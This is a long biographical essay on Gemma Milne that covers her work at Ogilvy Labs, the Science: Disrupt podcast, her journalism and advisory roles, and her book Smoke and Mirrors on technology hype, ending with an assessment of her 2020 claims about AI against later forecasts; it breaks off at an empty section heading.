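# Gemma Milne: from Science: Disrupt co-founder to author and researcher on technology hype

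## Mathematics, advertising and the founding of Science: Disrupt

Gemma Milne is a Scottish writer and academic who studies how people promote and fund new technologies. She wrote *Smoke and Mirrors: How Hype Obscures the Future and How to See Past It* (2020). She now lectures in innovation and technology management at the University of Glasgow, where she co-directs the Deep Tech Innovation Centre, according to her staff page, *Dr Gemma Milne*. Earlier she worked on share offerings at an investment bank, helped run an advertising account, scouted start-ups for an agency and co-founded Science: Disrupt, a podcast and events organisation that aimed to change how scientists work.

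Hype is exaggerated publicity that captures attention and raises expectations. Milne treats it as a tool that people can use well or badly. Deep tech is technology built on new science or engineering, such as quantum computing, fusion or biotechnology, and is usually slow and costly to bring to market. In a 2020 interview, FUTURES Podcast's *How Hype Obscures the Future w/ Gemma Milne*, Milne argued that hype about deep tech misleads people more easily than hype about consumer gadgets, because someone who knows no quantum physics seldom feels able to question an article about quantum computers. Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic study of how science and technology shape society and how society shapes them. Milne (2023) described this outlook in *New Research Fellow for Interdisciplinary Research on Digital Society and Economy*, arguing that knowing how a technology works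 is not enough, because its history, politics, economics and media coverage help to explain why it works or fails.

### From share offerings to Ogilvy Labs

Milne studied mathematics at St Andrews, according to *Gemma Milne*, a biography by her literary agents, Greene & Heaton. In *Why I'm Reading Marx*, a 2020 issue of her newsletter, Brain Reel, she recalled hating Modern Studies, the school subject where she encountered politics, because it seemed boring and far too subjective. She went on to pure maths. She remembered some facts about the American death penalty from the class, along with the idea that democracy and capitalism are inseparable, which she didn't examine for years.

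Milne began her career in the Equity Capital Markets department of an investment bank. Such departments sell initial public offerings, a company's first sale of shares to the public, and their staff have to get investors around the world excited about the company. She told FUTURES Podcast that it was really a sales job, "a hype job". She was junior and did not stay long, so she learned mostly by watching.

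At Ogilvy, an advertising agency owned by WPP, she started in account management for American Express. There she learnt that advertisers must know their audience and their message. She also saw how much money and research they put into steering people's beliefs through language, emotion and metaphor. She disliked the job and soon moved to Ogilvy Labs, the agency's innovation unit.

Ogilvy launched Labs in 2007, when mobile phones and Facebook were beginning to change advertising. By 2016 Milne was its Tech Innovation Strategist. That spring she won a place on the BIMA 100, a list of influential people in the British digital industry. The announcement, Little Black Book's *Ogilvy's Olivia Mullaney & Gemma Milne Make the BIMA 100 for 2016* (2016), describes her work as researching new technology, running sessions for staff and clients on where it might lead, and matching start-ups with brands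 that wanted to experiment. She had also just spoken about the branding of science at SXSW Interactive, a technology festival in Texas.

Milne credits this job with giving her a more nuanced understanding of hype. Clients would ask Ogilvy's innovation team for "something innovative", but those who took that request to a marketing agency did not necessarily want to change how their business worked. Such clients, she told FUTURES Podcast, wanted "to be seen to be innovative". Milne helped to create that impression, and she spoke at conferences about the innovation team's own work. She also helped clients see past hype. Having sat through start-up pitches all over the world, she advised them which companies to look at and which to avoid, and she sometimes pushed back when she thought a request for publicity was useless or irresponsible.

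She gave this account four years later, while promoting a book about hype, and may have simplified it in hindsight. But a colleague's remark from the time supports her. In Campaign India's *What does the future hold for agency labs?*, Tom Sharman, who worked in the same small team, compared an innovation department to a Rolex, saying that an agency does not strictly need one but it "looks good to clients". Amanda Mackenzie, speaking for clients in the same article, said a lab might decide her choice between two otherwise equal agencies. Some clients did want actual innovation. In The Drum's *The demise of Ogilvy Labs spotlights the agency challenges of honouring innovation* (2016), marketers from L'Oréal, Airbnb and Made.com said they needed new services instead of campaigns because they feared their business models would become redundant.

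Ogilvy closed Labs in August 2016. Campaign India's *Ogilvy Labs shuts down* (2016) reported that Nicole Yershon, the unit's director, announced the closure on Twitter on 8 August, and that the agency made the whole team redundant to cut costs. Annette King, the chief executive of Ogilvy & Mather UK, said that Labs had done its job, since every agency in the group now innovated in its own field. Yershon said more bluntly that people who bring in no revenue are always in a precarious position. The Drum concluded more broadly that innovation was part of Ogilvy's sales pitch but had no comparable place in its business model. That is a little harsh on an agency that had kept the unit going for nine years, but it fits what Milne had noticed about the clients and suggests that the agency shared some of their weakness. Milne turned to freelance writing and kept attending the same conferences and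 hearing the same pitches, now as a journalist.

### Science: Disrupt

Milne had already founded Science: Disrupt in April 2016 with Lawrence Yolland, a doctoral student in computational biology at University College London (UCL). They described it as a media platform for challenging the way scientists do science. They set out their case in a trade magazine, *Laboratory News*, on 12 August, four days after Yershon's announcement, and the author note still listed Milne's job at Ogilvy Labs.

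Milne and Yolland (2016) argued in *Time to disrupt* that science done right is free from political bias, financial pressure, cultural judgement and time restrictions, and that what they called the science industry had fallen far short of this ideal. Readers had to pay thousands to access critical papers, and only specialists could understand the results. Nobody respected a contributor without an accredited degree. Researchers needed a political rationale to win funding and had to play the publishing "game" to win promotion. They presented important findings on paper posters. The most serious charge was that anyone who campaigned for open access (free public access to research papers) or challenged the way scientists communicate damaged their own career. If that is right, the system punishes the people most likely to fix it, which is a good reason to build a platform outside it.

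Milne and Yolland offered no figures or cases, and their ideal is open to doubt, since research has always needed funding. Their early podcast guests supplied some of the missing detail. In July 2016 Ross Mounce, a Cambridge researcher and journal editor, talked about the cost of making research open and about archaic review processes. In May 2017 they spoke to Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student working on data fraud, who had upset people by adapting and running Statcheck, a program that scans tens of thousands of papers and tests the credibility of their findings. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the open-access publisher PLOS, came on the show the same month, just after announcing a run for the US Senate.

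The first live event took place on 2 August 2016, less than a week before the news about Labs. The speakers came from the start-up Desktop Genetics, Imperial College London and Tech City UK, which sent a journalist. Milne and Yolland wanted an entrepreneur, an academic and a tech writer in one room because they might disagree. Interest was greater than the founders had expected, and they had already filled the podcast schedule to the end of September.

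The podcast became the core of the project. Its tagline was "The science podcast that's not about the science", and the interviews, most of them between half an hour and fifty minutes long, dealt with how people fund, publish, build and sell research. The episodes in Metacast's *Radical Science* (2018), a listing under the show's later name, run from June 2016 to February 2018 and give a good sense of the guests:

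- campaigners for open science and open laboratory hardware, among them the neuroscientists Tom Baden and Andre Chagas, who built a do-it-yourself laboratory tool called the FlyPi;
- founders and chief executives, such as Chad Rigetti of the quantum-computing start-up Rigetti Computing, who discussed what it is like to compete with Google, and Emily Leproust of the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience;
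- people who fund or train science start-ups, from the accelerators IndieBio and RebelBio and the fund Breakout Labs;
- and a scattering of others, including the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, the former MP Julian Huppert and Jackie Hunter, whose company used machine learning to find overlooked drug candidates in published research.

The forty-sixth episode, from October 2017, is a good example of the format. Its guest, Bethan Wolfenden, had co-founded Bento Bioworks, which makes a laptop-sized laboratory for simple DNA analysis. Jenny Molloy, a synthetic biologist and later a guest herself, noted in *Science Disrupt Podcast with Bethan Wolfenden & open-source lab-tech* that Wolfenden talked candidly about leaving a PhD for the company and the difficulty of crowdfunding the product. Molloy also reported, from the founders' weekly memo, that they had joined a Royal Society workshop on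 collaboration in science, where they concentrated on open-source laboratory equipment.

By this stage Science: Disrupt produced podcasts, events and articles and had a sizeable community online and off, according to Peters Fraser + Dunlop's *Gemma Milne*, another agency biography. The project covered biotechnology, energy, space, health and advanced computing as well as academic research. Milne won a Best Startup Founder award in 2018. The founders sought both to open science up and to help entrepreneurs take it to market. Many guests had a company to promote, though hype did sometimes come up as a problem. In December 2017, for instance, Erin Kim of the non-profit New Harvest discussed how to communicate about lab-grown meat in a field prone to "hype or hysteria".

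Milne's optimism in these years is clearest in an interview about the Helsinki Challenge, a Finnish programme that put senior scientists through something like a start-up accelerator. Yolland had found it on Twitter, and Milne visited one of its workshops in October. In Helsinki Challenge's *Gemma Milne*, she said that science needed disruption both in how people do research and in how results get out of the lab, and that she wanted it to move faster. Many scientists blamed a lack of money or university rules, but Milne thought a supportive culture and a team to pull people together would be enough. She said that one project's process already existed and only needed commercialising, and asked of another, "who isn't interested in a 3D printed kidney?" She advised the finalists to spend time and money on communication, because she saw their failure to win over people outside their own field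 as the biggest hurdle.

The tip was reasonable for a competitor and came naturally to someone trained in advertising, but it also favours teams that talk well. By 2020 Milne had come to object to that advantage. She told FUTURES Podcast it was unfair that a good speaker like herself should have more say over the future than a great engineer who explains things badly.

### The founders reconsider "disruption"

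The show slowed down in 2018 and 2019. *Radical Science*, the dated episode list on the podcast's host, Libsyn, has seven episodes in 2019 and none between 16 September 2019 and 26 April 2020. The last interview before the gap already had a more cautious subject. According to Science Disrupt's notes, Harriet Brettle of Astroscale, a company working on space debris, discussed what responsible innovation in the space industry would look like.

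Milne and Yolland returned with an eight-minute episode on *Smoke and Mirrors*, published the week before. They released seventeen episodes in about six months, and the third and fourth show their change of direction. On 19 May they interviewed Wendy Liu about the myth of meritocracy and innovation beyond capitalism. Her book *Abolish Silicon Valley* describes how she lost faith in start-ups. A week later they discussed their own slogan in Science Disrupt's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Disrupting Science*. In the notes, they promised to explain how and why their ideas had changed in four years. They thought academics had become more openly critical of their own institutions since 2016. Although start-up founders and investors had been among their favourite guests, they now criticised the "cult of personality" around consultants, start-ups and venture capitalists, which they said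 could make a mockery of science and technology.

Milne explained part of the reason in Brain Reel that same week. While researching the book, she had become convinced that however much people reformed science and technology, the problems stemmed from something bigger, outside the field's control and expertise. She had begun reading Marx's *Capital* to find words for it, and had finished one chapter. She wrote that the episode on disruption was an attempt to be more honest and realistic about what was happening in science and tech. It included a "mini rant" about venture capitalists and their recent investment in the audio app Clubhouse. She admitted that her argument was still vague, but her view had changed since Helsinki, where she had thought that culture and a good team could get science moving. She now doubted that reform from inside science could go far enough.

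Guests in the following months discussed the bigger causes. In August 2020 the economist Rob Larson described how the five largest technology companies grew so big and how they shield themselves from competition. In October the historian of science Audra Wolfe discussed organised labour, a union for scientists and "the myth of apolitical science". That last phrase contrasts with the 2016 article, in which Milne and Yolland started from the belief that good science is free of political bias. In January 2021 Lee Vinsel and Andrew Russell argued against "innovation speak" and for maintenance, the unglamorous work that keeps existing things running. In February Milne interviewed Adrian Daub, a Stanford professor of literature, about the ideas behind Silicon Valley.

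Inviting someone onto the podcast did not mean endorsing their views, and there is little evidence of Yolland's part in the change beyond the notes he shared with Milne. The founders also kept their 2016 complaints about bad incentives and a lack of openness in science. When Stuart Ritchie came on in September 2020 to discuss fraud, bias and negligence in research, they called it a return to the podcast's roots, according to Metacast's *Radical Science*. But they had added ownership and labour to their concerns, and no longer saw start-ups as the cure.

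The founders also renamed the show Radical Science at some point between late May and mid-October 2020. The notes to the episode of 12 May still give the Twitter handle @sciencedisrupt, and at the end of that month Milne still called the show Science Disrupt, though without the colon. The episode notes of 16 October, on the Apple Podcasts page for *Radical Science*, give @radicalscipod. One reviewer on Apple Podcasts disliked the new direction, calling the show "Light on science, heavy on social justice" and complaining that it had almost no data and that its experts gave opinions with little backing. This is only one review, but the point about data has some force, and it would have applied equally to the 2016 manifesto.

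The Daub interview, dated 25 February 2021, is the latest episode listed in both Libsyn and a more recent directory, Pod Engine's *Radical Science*. By the academic year 2021–22, Milne was a doctoral student in STS at UCL, according to the department's own podcast, WeAreSTS, in *Gemma Milne talks about her book, SMOKE AND MIRRORS, the STS1Book 2021-22*. Her Glasgow staff page still listed her as co-host of Radical Science in December 2026, nearly six years after the Daub interview.

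## Journalism, public speaking and advisory work

Milne went freelance after Ogilvy made her redundant in 2016, and within two years she was writing for national media as well as the marketing press. Her speaker biography for SXSW 2018 lists the BBC, The Guardian, Adweek, Imperica and Ogilvydo, an Ogilvy publication. She also became the Deep Tech and Science Startup Contributor for Forbes Europe. Little, Brown, the publisher of *Smoke and Mirrors*, adds CNBC, Quartz and Offscreen Magazine, and the University of Glasgow adds WIRED.

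Much of this work was about start-ups based on difficult science and their investors. In 2019, Milne interviewed Christophe Jurczak for Forbes about the prospects for European quantum-computing start-ups. Jurczak runs Quantonation, a French venture fund launched in 2018 to back early-stage "Deep Physics" companies. According to Inside Quantum Technology's digest of the interview, *Perspectives on 2019 Investments for Quantum Computing Startups in EU*, the fund had recently invested in KETS, a Bristol company that puts quantum encryption on a chip, and LightOn, a Paris start-up that uses optical hardware to speed up machine learning. Jurczak said that European investors were seeing far more opportunities than a year earlier and that most of the interest was in software. A second Inside Quantum Technology digest, *Quantonation CEO Discusses European Early-Stage Investment in Quantum Tech* (2019),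 appears to cover the same conversation but credits it to Science: Disrupt. It refers to the software business as "quantum computing as a service".

Investors in quantum start-ups gain when other people expect those companies to do well soon. Jurczak's fund, Quantonation, publicised Milne's article on its website in *Interview of Christophe Jurczak*, and looked forward to "an exciting year in Europe". Her headline began with "The Investor View", so readers could tell whose forecast they were getting. But however hard she pressed him, the article was useful publicity for the fund. This is difficult to avoid when the best-informed sources usually have a financial stake in what they discuss.

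Invested Investor's *Scouting for deep tech and science start-ups*, the notes to a podcast for start-up investors, recommends the Forbes interview and two articles Milne wrote, *What your phone could tell you about your health* for the BBC and *Is the fake meat revolution lacking in creativity?* for Creation: Open Minds. Judging by their titles, the BBC article explained a technology and the other questioned a fashionable industry. Milne returned to meat substitutes in her book.

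She also wrote for at least one company's magazine, since the cybersecurity firm Kaspersky has an author page for her. Such magazines exist partly to make the company look good. Their articles need not praise its products, but this work is a little awkward given what Milne said in 2020 about journalists and marketing.

### "Whizz-bang" and critical thinking

Luke Robert Mason, the host of FUTURES Podcast, asked Milne that year whether science and technology journalism was stronger than ever. She said she had not done the analysis to know, but she divided science communication into what she called "whizz-bang", which tells the audience that something is amazing, and critical thinking, which gives people enough information to argue about it. In her view, whizz-bang gets most of the money and government interest, partly because of its ties to education, and most platforms concentrate on it.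 She thought even WIRED, which sometimes did critical work really well, fell back into whizz-bang at other times.

Milne did not object to whizz-bang science stories, but she thought there were enough of them. When she was shown a meteor, she wanted to know why its arrival was so unlikely and what was problematic about it. She would rather hear what mathematicians are arguing about now than hear an explanation of the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's pitch as its source moves past. She said that in a good article, the writer should leave readers with the awkward open questions and ask what they think.

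Her reply to a remark about toilet paper shows what she meant. Mason described the shortages of early 2020 as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a rumour set off panic buying and the empty shelves set off more. Milne thought this was only part of the story. People who had been using toilet paper at work were now using it at home. Because offices buy in bulk from different suppliers, supermarkets suddenly faced demand they had not planned for, even if the country was using no more than before. She gave no figures, and panic buying may still have made things worse. But a listener learns something about how goods reach shops from her explanation, rather than mainly that other people are foolish, as in the rumour story.

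Milne also thought that while editors tell political reporters to hold the powerful to account, science and technology writers more often see their job as informing the public. Many got into the field because they love it. When they come across an exciting discovery, they first want to believe it and share it. Technology coverage also involves a lot of selling, because so many of the stories are about products. She wanted more of her colleagues to hold technology to account, which she described as a way of making it better.

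Milne herself raised the risk that encouraging people to question science can encourage climate denial and opposition to vaccines. She said she did not want the public to distrust experts, and recommended comparing sources and checking credentials, but admitted that she had no set procedure for deciding whom to trust. This leaves a gap in her advice, because people who reject vaccines also believe that they are thinking critically and comparing sources.

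### The advertisement on the Underground

Mason then asked whether she felt responsible for other people's innovations. He used to joke with the staff of the website Futurism that their articles on blockchain moved the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Milne said she did feel responsible, "a hundred percent", and described an advertisement she had seen in a London Underground station about a year before. It showed a start-up's app on a phone, under the word "Astounding" and the name Forbes, but did not mention the Forbes article's title or writer.

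The missing name mattered because Forbes publishes many outside contributors as well as its own journalists. Some contributors are journalists, as Milne was, but many are not, and she said that Forbes edits contributors' articles less thoroughly than those of its staff. A contributor who loves an app can therefore call it astounding without an editor asking for much justification. When the company quotes that one word and credits only Forbes, a passenger on the platform takes one enthusiast's opinion for the judgement of a famous business magazine.

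Milne did not name the start-up or say who had written the word, so it may have come from a staff journalist. Her point holds either way, because the passenger could not tell. The thought that a company could use her own work like this scared "the living daylights" out of her. She did not want to be part of anyone's marketing campaign and rarely took anything from a press release. "I'm not here to be your megaphone," she said. She thought this caution was one reason she published less than she would have liked, and wondered if she sometimes overdid it.

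She also thought readers should ask, before sharing a story, who is speaking, on what platform, and whether that person is selling something, and that anyone passing a message on should pause for longer than someone who only glances at it. This is sensible advice for reading an article online, but it would have done little for the passenger. The passenger could see that the start-up was selling something but could not find out who had praised it unless Forbes or the advertiser supplied the name.

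Milne was wary of Forbes's 30 Under 30 list for similar reasons. She called it a "pseudo" measure of success, since anyone can apply, though she accepted that it was a good way to sift people. She put Twitter's blue tick for verified users in the same category, and joked about having one herself. Her own publicity also relied on signs of this kind, which a freelancer with a book to sell would probably struggle to do without. Little, Brown mentions that she won a Best Future Leader prize from the trade magazine Information Age in 2017 and was a finalist for a freelancer award.

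### Speaking to advertisers, founders and the public

Milne built a speaking career alongside her writing, giving keynotes at SXSW, TEDx and advertising events including Cannes Lions, Dubai Lynx and Stream, which is run by Ogilvy's parent company, WPP. Her literary agents, Greene & Heaton, give most prominence to her TEDx talk, *Why Everyone Should Care Why the Sky is Blue*. They describe it as a much-praised example of how to tell the public about academia's internal struggles, and say it influenced the creation of a start-up for opening up scientific knowledge. They name neither the start-up nor the people who praised the talk, so the claim of influence is hard to assess. The talk's theme does fit what Science: Disrupt was campaigning for at the time.

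At SXSW in 2018, Milne appeared on the panel *Building an Ecosystem for Science Startups* with Dominic Falcão of the investor Deep Science Ventures, Ana Florescu of the design agency Science Practice and Harry Destecroix of the company Ziylo. In their own description of the panel, the participants asked what would happen if starting a science company were as easy as starting a digital one. They wanted a supportive environment for scientists who hoped to build ventures outside universities and established industry. They described Science: Disrupt as an organisation "whose goal is to promote scientific innovation".

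In 2018 Milne was happy to promote science start-ups in public, which is a different job from holding technology to account. Nobody on the panel came from outside the world of science ventures to ask whether science needed more start-ups. On Nathalie Nahai's podcast in May 2020, she discussed the more basic question of whether people should stop trying to fix broken systems and look first at the values on which those systems were built (Nahai, 2020, *Hype, Complexity & Re-designing Systems Upon New Values*).

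Milne also told FUTURES Podcast about an exercise she used with conference audiences. She asked people to raise a hand if they played one musical instrument, then two, then three. By five there might be one hand left. Then she asked who had an opinion about the new Beyoncé album, and lots of hands went up. She argued that people can judge music without being able to play it, and can have views on cars and pollution without knowing how an engine works. The comparison is a good way to give a shy audience confidence. It works less well for technical claims, because anyone can listen to an album but hardly anyone can check whether a quantum computer does what its maker claims. It works better for the questions Milne cared about most, such as who pays for a technology and whether people need it.

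Her later clients and appearances included Microsoft, Pfizer, HSBC, KPMG, Google and the NHS, according to the speaker bureau Engage, which offers her as a keynote speaker, moderator and host. She continued this work after becoming a lecturer, and London Tech Week billed her as a journalist, researcher and author.

### Assessing, judging and scouting

During the same years Milne helped several organisations to choose between new technologies:

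- For the European Commission, she assessed start-ups' applications to Horizon 2020, the European Union's research funding programme, and specialised in health, biotech, pharmaceuticals and medical devices.
- She was also an assessor for Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency.
- She sat on the innovation jury at SXSW and on another for the International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences, which runs the Webby Awards.
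- The World Economic Forum made her a Global Shaper, a member of its network of young people who run local projects.
- And she was a scout for Backed VC, a venture capital firm.

A venture scout looks for promising start-ups for a fund without being on its staff. Scouts tend to be founders, writers or other people who meet new companies before investors do. They introduce the company, and the fund decides whether to invest. Many funds give the scout a share of any profit, and some also give the scout a small budget to invest directly. Milne's published biographies do not give her terms with Backed or name any company she introduced to it.

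According to Invested Investor, Milne also worked closely with young deep-tech companies on their "equity stories", the case a company makes to persuade people to buy its shares. Science: Disrupt offered science start-ups advice on pitching and helped investors find them. So Milne was reporting on deep tech while coaching some of its companies, looking for others for a fund and advising on which should get public money.

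This gave her an unusually good view of what companies say in grant applications and private pitches, rather than to journalists, which would have made it easier for her to tell when a public claim was inflated. Her coaching did not necessarily conflict with her criticism of hype. In 2020 she advised founders to distinguish clearly between what they had done and what they hoped to do, and told them that candour would win respect from the investors and policymakers who mattered to them.

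The arrangement also had risks. A scout with a share in the profits has a reason to want good coverage for the companies she has introduced. Founders may talk differently to a reporter who could introduce them to a fund, and an assessor sees confidential plans that would interest editors and investors. But an actual conflict of interest would have required Milne to write about a company she was also advising, assessing or scouting, or to use confidential information, and there is no evidence that she did either.

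Milne was open about her roles. Her Little, Brown biography lists Forbes, the European Commission and Backed together, and Invested Investor described both her journalism and her work for start-ups. These profiles fairly disclosed her jobs but did not cover individual companies, and readers of her articles would not necessarily have seen them. Milne told readers to follow "the flow of money" when deciding whom to trust. To do that with her own work, they would have needed a note under each article stating whether she had any connection with the companies in it.

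By about 2023 she no longer worked for Backed, the Commission or the World Economic Forum, according to Engage, but she was still assessing for Innovate UK and judging at SXSW. From 2023 to 2025 she taught on a science journalism course at the University of Glasgow.

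## Smoke and Mirrors and the argument about hype

Milne set out to write an "angry, hype-busting book", according to The Quantum Insider's *TQD Exclusive* (2020). She was frustrated by five-minute start-up pitches that misled their audiences and by headlines about robots taking people's jobs. She interviewed about 60 people and asked each to define hype. Nearly all reacted emotionally and described it as an annoyance that gets in the way of the truth. Milne had started from the same view, but she gradually came to see hype as a tool. The book, which Robinson published on 23 April 2020, was more balanced than she had first intended.

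*Smoke and Mirrors* covers nine fields in three parts. The first part deals with food, cancer treatment and batteries, the second with fusion energy, space and quantum computing, and the third with brain-computer interfaces, AI and the search for extraterrestrial life. Milne wanted to call it *Grounding the Moonshots*, but dropped the title on advice that nobody outside the tech industry would understand it. She told Chloë Smith of the Berwick Literary Festival that she looked for "weird facts that just by their very existence expose an entire system".

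The published title comes from her central comparison. People who go to a magic show agree to let the magician fool them. Deliberately fooling people without their consent is lying, and Milne put fake news and disinformation in this category. Hype can cause a third kind of fooling, which she called accidental. A speaker exaggerates to get attention, without meaning to deceive anyone, and the message reaches people who don't know the context and take it literally. Investors at a biotech pitch may understand that "we're going to cure cancer" means the company has a patent and years of trials ahead, but a patient who reads the same words in a headline may not.

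Because the harm comes from lost context, Milne's main advice was to restore it by asking "depending on what?" In *This interview about hype will blow your mind* (Bowman, 2020), she gave the example of whether AI will cure cancer, which depends on funding, regulation, the individual patient and the country's healthcare system. A reader can identify these factors without knowing any oncology.

### Vertical farming

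Vertical farms grow crops indoors in stacked layers, often in or near cities. Their supporters present them as a way to feed the world. Luke Robert Mason put their case to Milne on FUTURES Podcast, saying that vertical farming was 120 times more efficient than field farming, used less energy, and saved fuel because nobody had to ship the food halfway across the country.

Milne replied that vertical farms were currently getting "expensive salads to people who live in cities". She said they grew salad leaves efficiently, but not potatoes, so the world still needed fields and lorries to carry the crops. The farms also did nothing about soil depletion in those fields and used a lot of energy. She rejected the point about fuel too, because a small van making many stops in a city can be less efficient than a lorry on a long run. She first told Mason flatly that he was wrong, then said it depended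 on the journey. The second answer is better, and it follows from her own test. Neither offered a source, and Mason didn't say what his figure of 120 measured.

Milne thought the gap between claim and reality did damage because "feeding the world" covered both companies that help to feed hungry people and companies that sell food to comparatively wealthy people. Investment in agricultural technology had risen sharply, but she said most of the money was going to Deliveroo and similar companies. Anyone who saw only the total could conclude that investors were tackling hunger, even if nobody had lied.

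Her argument about wasted money is weaker, because the investors who backed a delivery app would not necessarily have spent the money on farming in poor countries instead. Hype is more likely to do harm by making governments and donors complacent, since they have less reason to act if they believe somebody else is solving the problem.

In his 2020 review of *Smoke and Mirrors* for Popsciencebooks, the science writer Brian Clegg complained that only a couple of the food chapter's 33 pages were about hype. He found the discussion of farming well rounded, but he had hoped for an account of where hype comes from and was surprised that university press offices were not even in the index. Milne's method does need that much detail about farming, because readers can't tell what a claim depends on until they know how the system works. But Clegg was right that the book pays little attention to the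 people who produce the hype.

### Hype that pays for the future

Mason mainly objected that hype can make its promises come true. A bold claim can keep a deep-tech company funded until it has something to sell. He pointed out that when Elon Musk announces a plan, share prices move, and the money helps build what Musk described.

Milne accepted that hype works, and gave the example of D-Wave, a Canadian quantum-computing company that hyped its machines to attract investors. She thought this could be called responsible at first. But when journalists misreported what the machines did, the company let the errors stand and benefited from the attention. It ended up with funding, customers and a product that some people found useful. In *Looking beyond the hype*, a review in Delft University of Technology's magazine Delta, Christian Jongeneel called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The claim may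 have been incorrect, he wrote, but it raised enough capital to build "something that resembles a quantum computer".

The case doesn't fit easily with Milne's idea of accidental fooling, because a company that knows people have misunderstood it, and profits from saying nothing, is no longer fooling them by accident. Milne described such silence as verging on misinformation. She compared such hype to a placebo, which may work even though the doctor has deceived the patient. The investors might also have put their money into something better, though she admitted that this depends on whether funding is zero-sum.

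She was harsher about Musk, whose methods she called "highly immoral", and said that a high share price did not prove that a company's products were any good. Her deeper reply to Mason was about consent. Even if an exaggeration eventually leads to success, the people it fooled had no say in whether it was fair, so success alone didn't settle the matter for her. This doesn't refute him, and honest founders still have to compete for money against less honest ones.

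Milne tried to follow her own rule when she advertised the book on Facebook, writing that she had "wanted" to create a book that did certain things rather than promising that it would do them. Someone commented that she should have tried harder. Her publisher, Hachette, was less careful. After saying that hype can be combated, it wrote in *Smoke & Mirrors* (2020), "This book is your guide to doing just that."

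D-Wave's claims have remained controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Insert D-Wave Post Here*, had already written that people kept claiming big speed-ups from its devices and that these claims still needed careful scrutiny. After the book came out, the physicist Giuseppe Carleo co-wrote a challenge to another of the company's results. He told Scientific American that it was becoming "more and more problematic" for private quantum companies to use prominent journals to broadcast their work. The magazine warned that such disputes could burst an investment bubble and harm the whole field. Milne had similarly said in 2020 that hype could slow the science of quantum computing.

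Her chapter on space drew the opposite complaint from space enthusiasts, who told her she was too hard on the hype. She argued that the real space industry was a satellite business, which made its money by building and launching satellites and selling their data and communications. Hotels and asteroid mines were still fantasies, and she thought it ridiculous to suggest that mining asteroids would end war. Yet The Spectator Australia's *How far should we go?* (2020) accused her of hyping space herself, quoting her praise for "incredible trailblazers" in the commercial sector. She seems to have admired the companies while doubting some of the grander visions. The enthusiasts do have one good argument, that an industry's current revenue doesn't show what it could become. Milne herself called fusion energy "properly transformative", although it had no customers either.

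### Robots, consent and jobs

Jennifer Chubb of the University of York describes the AI chapter in her review of *Smoke & Mirrors* for the British Society for Literature and Science. The chapter begins with Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, climbing stairs and leaping between boxes. Milne found the robots eerily lifelike, but pointed out that people code and choreograph their movements. She argued that headlines about humans losing control distract from existing problems, such as biased data.

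Milne also argued that people cannot consent to a decision if they don't know how or why a system reached it. One of her examples, which The Spectator Australia retells, is a 19-year-old New Yorker arrested on a firearms charge. An AI system analysed the DNA on the gun, and he went to prison for 15 years. The company behind the software refused to let anyone examine its source code because this could hurt its profits.

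Milne then turned to moral philosophy and the trolley problem, which asks whether someone should divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. Chubb thought this a reasonable, if overused, starting point, but thought the chapter should also have covered the philosopher Shannon Vallor's work on the character people need to live well with new technology, and feminist relational ethics, which starts from people's relationships and dependence on one another. The omission weakens the chapter, because the trolley problem is about one choice in an emergency, while Milne was more interested in the people who design, sell and buy a system long before anything goes wrong. Relational ethics would have given her a better way to discuss the power they have over everyone else.

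Milne made her best argument about responsibility by rewriting the headline "Robots are stealing your jobs", which makes the robot responsible. She told Dawn Walter, the founder of the Anthropology + Technology Conference, that one could say instead that corporate executives are deciding which tasks to automate and replacing human labour as a result. Both sentences describe the same change, but the first leads to conversations about robot rights and the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines outrun human control, while the second leads to conversations about corporate power, retraining and universal basic income. She wanted people to know whom to question about automation, and wasn't claiming that automation is bad.

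An executive could answer that competitors are automating too, and that a company that refuses will go under. That is sometimes true, but it only spreads the responsibility to investors, customers and legislators, not to the robot.

Milne's own wording was not neutral either. On FUTURES Podcast, she said that a tax on robots sounds appealing, while a tax on innovative companies that automate efficiently sounds like a punishment, although the two could be the same policy. She advised people on the employees' side, as she was, to talk about taxing robots but never about robots stealing jobs. This is sound campaigning from a former advertiser, but talking about taxing robots also obscures the company's role, which is what she objected to in the headline.

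### How the claims about AI have fared

Milne also said in 2020 that AI was narrow and limited, and that it was "probably" the most overhyped of her nine fields. Both claims depend at least in part on how good AI is, unlike the argument about responsibility.

"Narrow" was a fair description at the time, and Milne presented it as the current state of the technology, not as a permanent limit. It no longer fits, because a single chatbot can now write software and also come close to the best human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems equal or beat the best people at traditional forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind those systems.

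The other claim is harder to judge because "overhyped" has two meanings. Milne called AI overhyped because people talked about it more than about the other fields and kept repeating very simplified stories to a huge audience. Later progress in AI can't disprove that. But "overhyped" usually means that a technology will deliver less than its promoters promise, and in that sense the recent evidence goes against her.

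Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. It seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

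Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right, though forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. Todd's review starts in 2025, so it can't show whether people expected too much of AI in 2020. It does show that someone who kept discounting whatever AI companies said would have made worse predictions than someone who believed them and allowed for some delay. Milne told Walter that disbelieving everything is as absolutist as believing everything. It is also useful to ask "depending on what?" about a dismissal.

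Todd found no large effects of AI on employment or economic growth so far. If they do come, Milne's point about executives will matter more than it did in 2020, because executives can automate more tasks with better AI. One of her comparisons has dated. She wrote that humans are Sherlock Holmes and AI is Watson, who assists, does not drive and is never to blame. By April 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with a success rate of 80%. A system that does this alone is directing some of the work, even if people are still to blame for mistakes.

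### Reviews and a common reading

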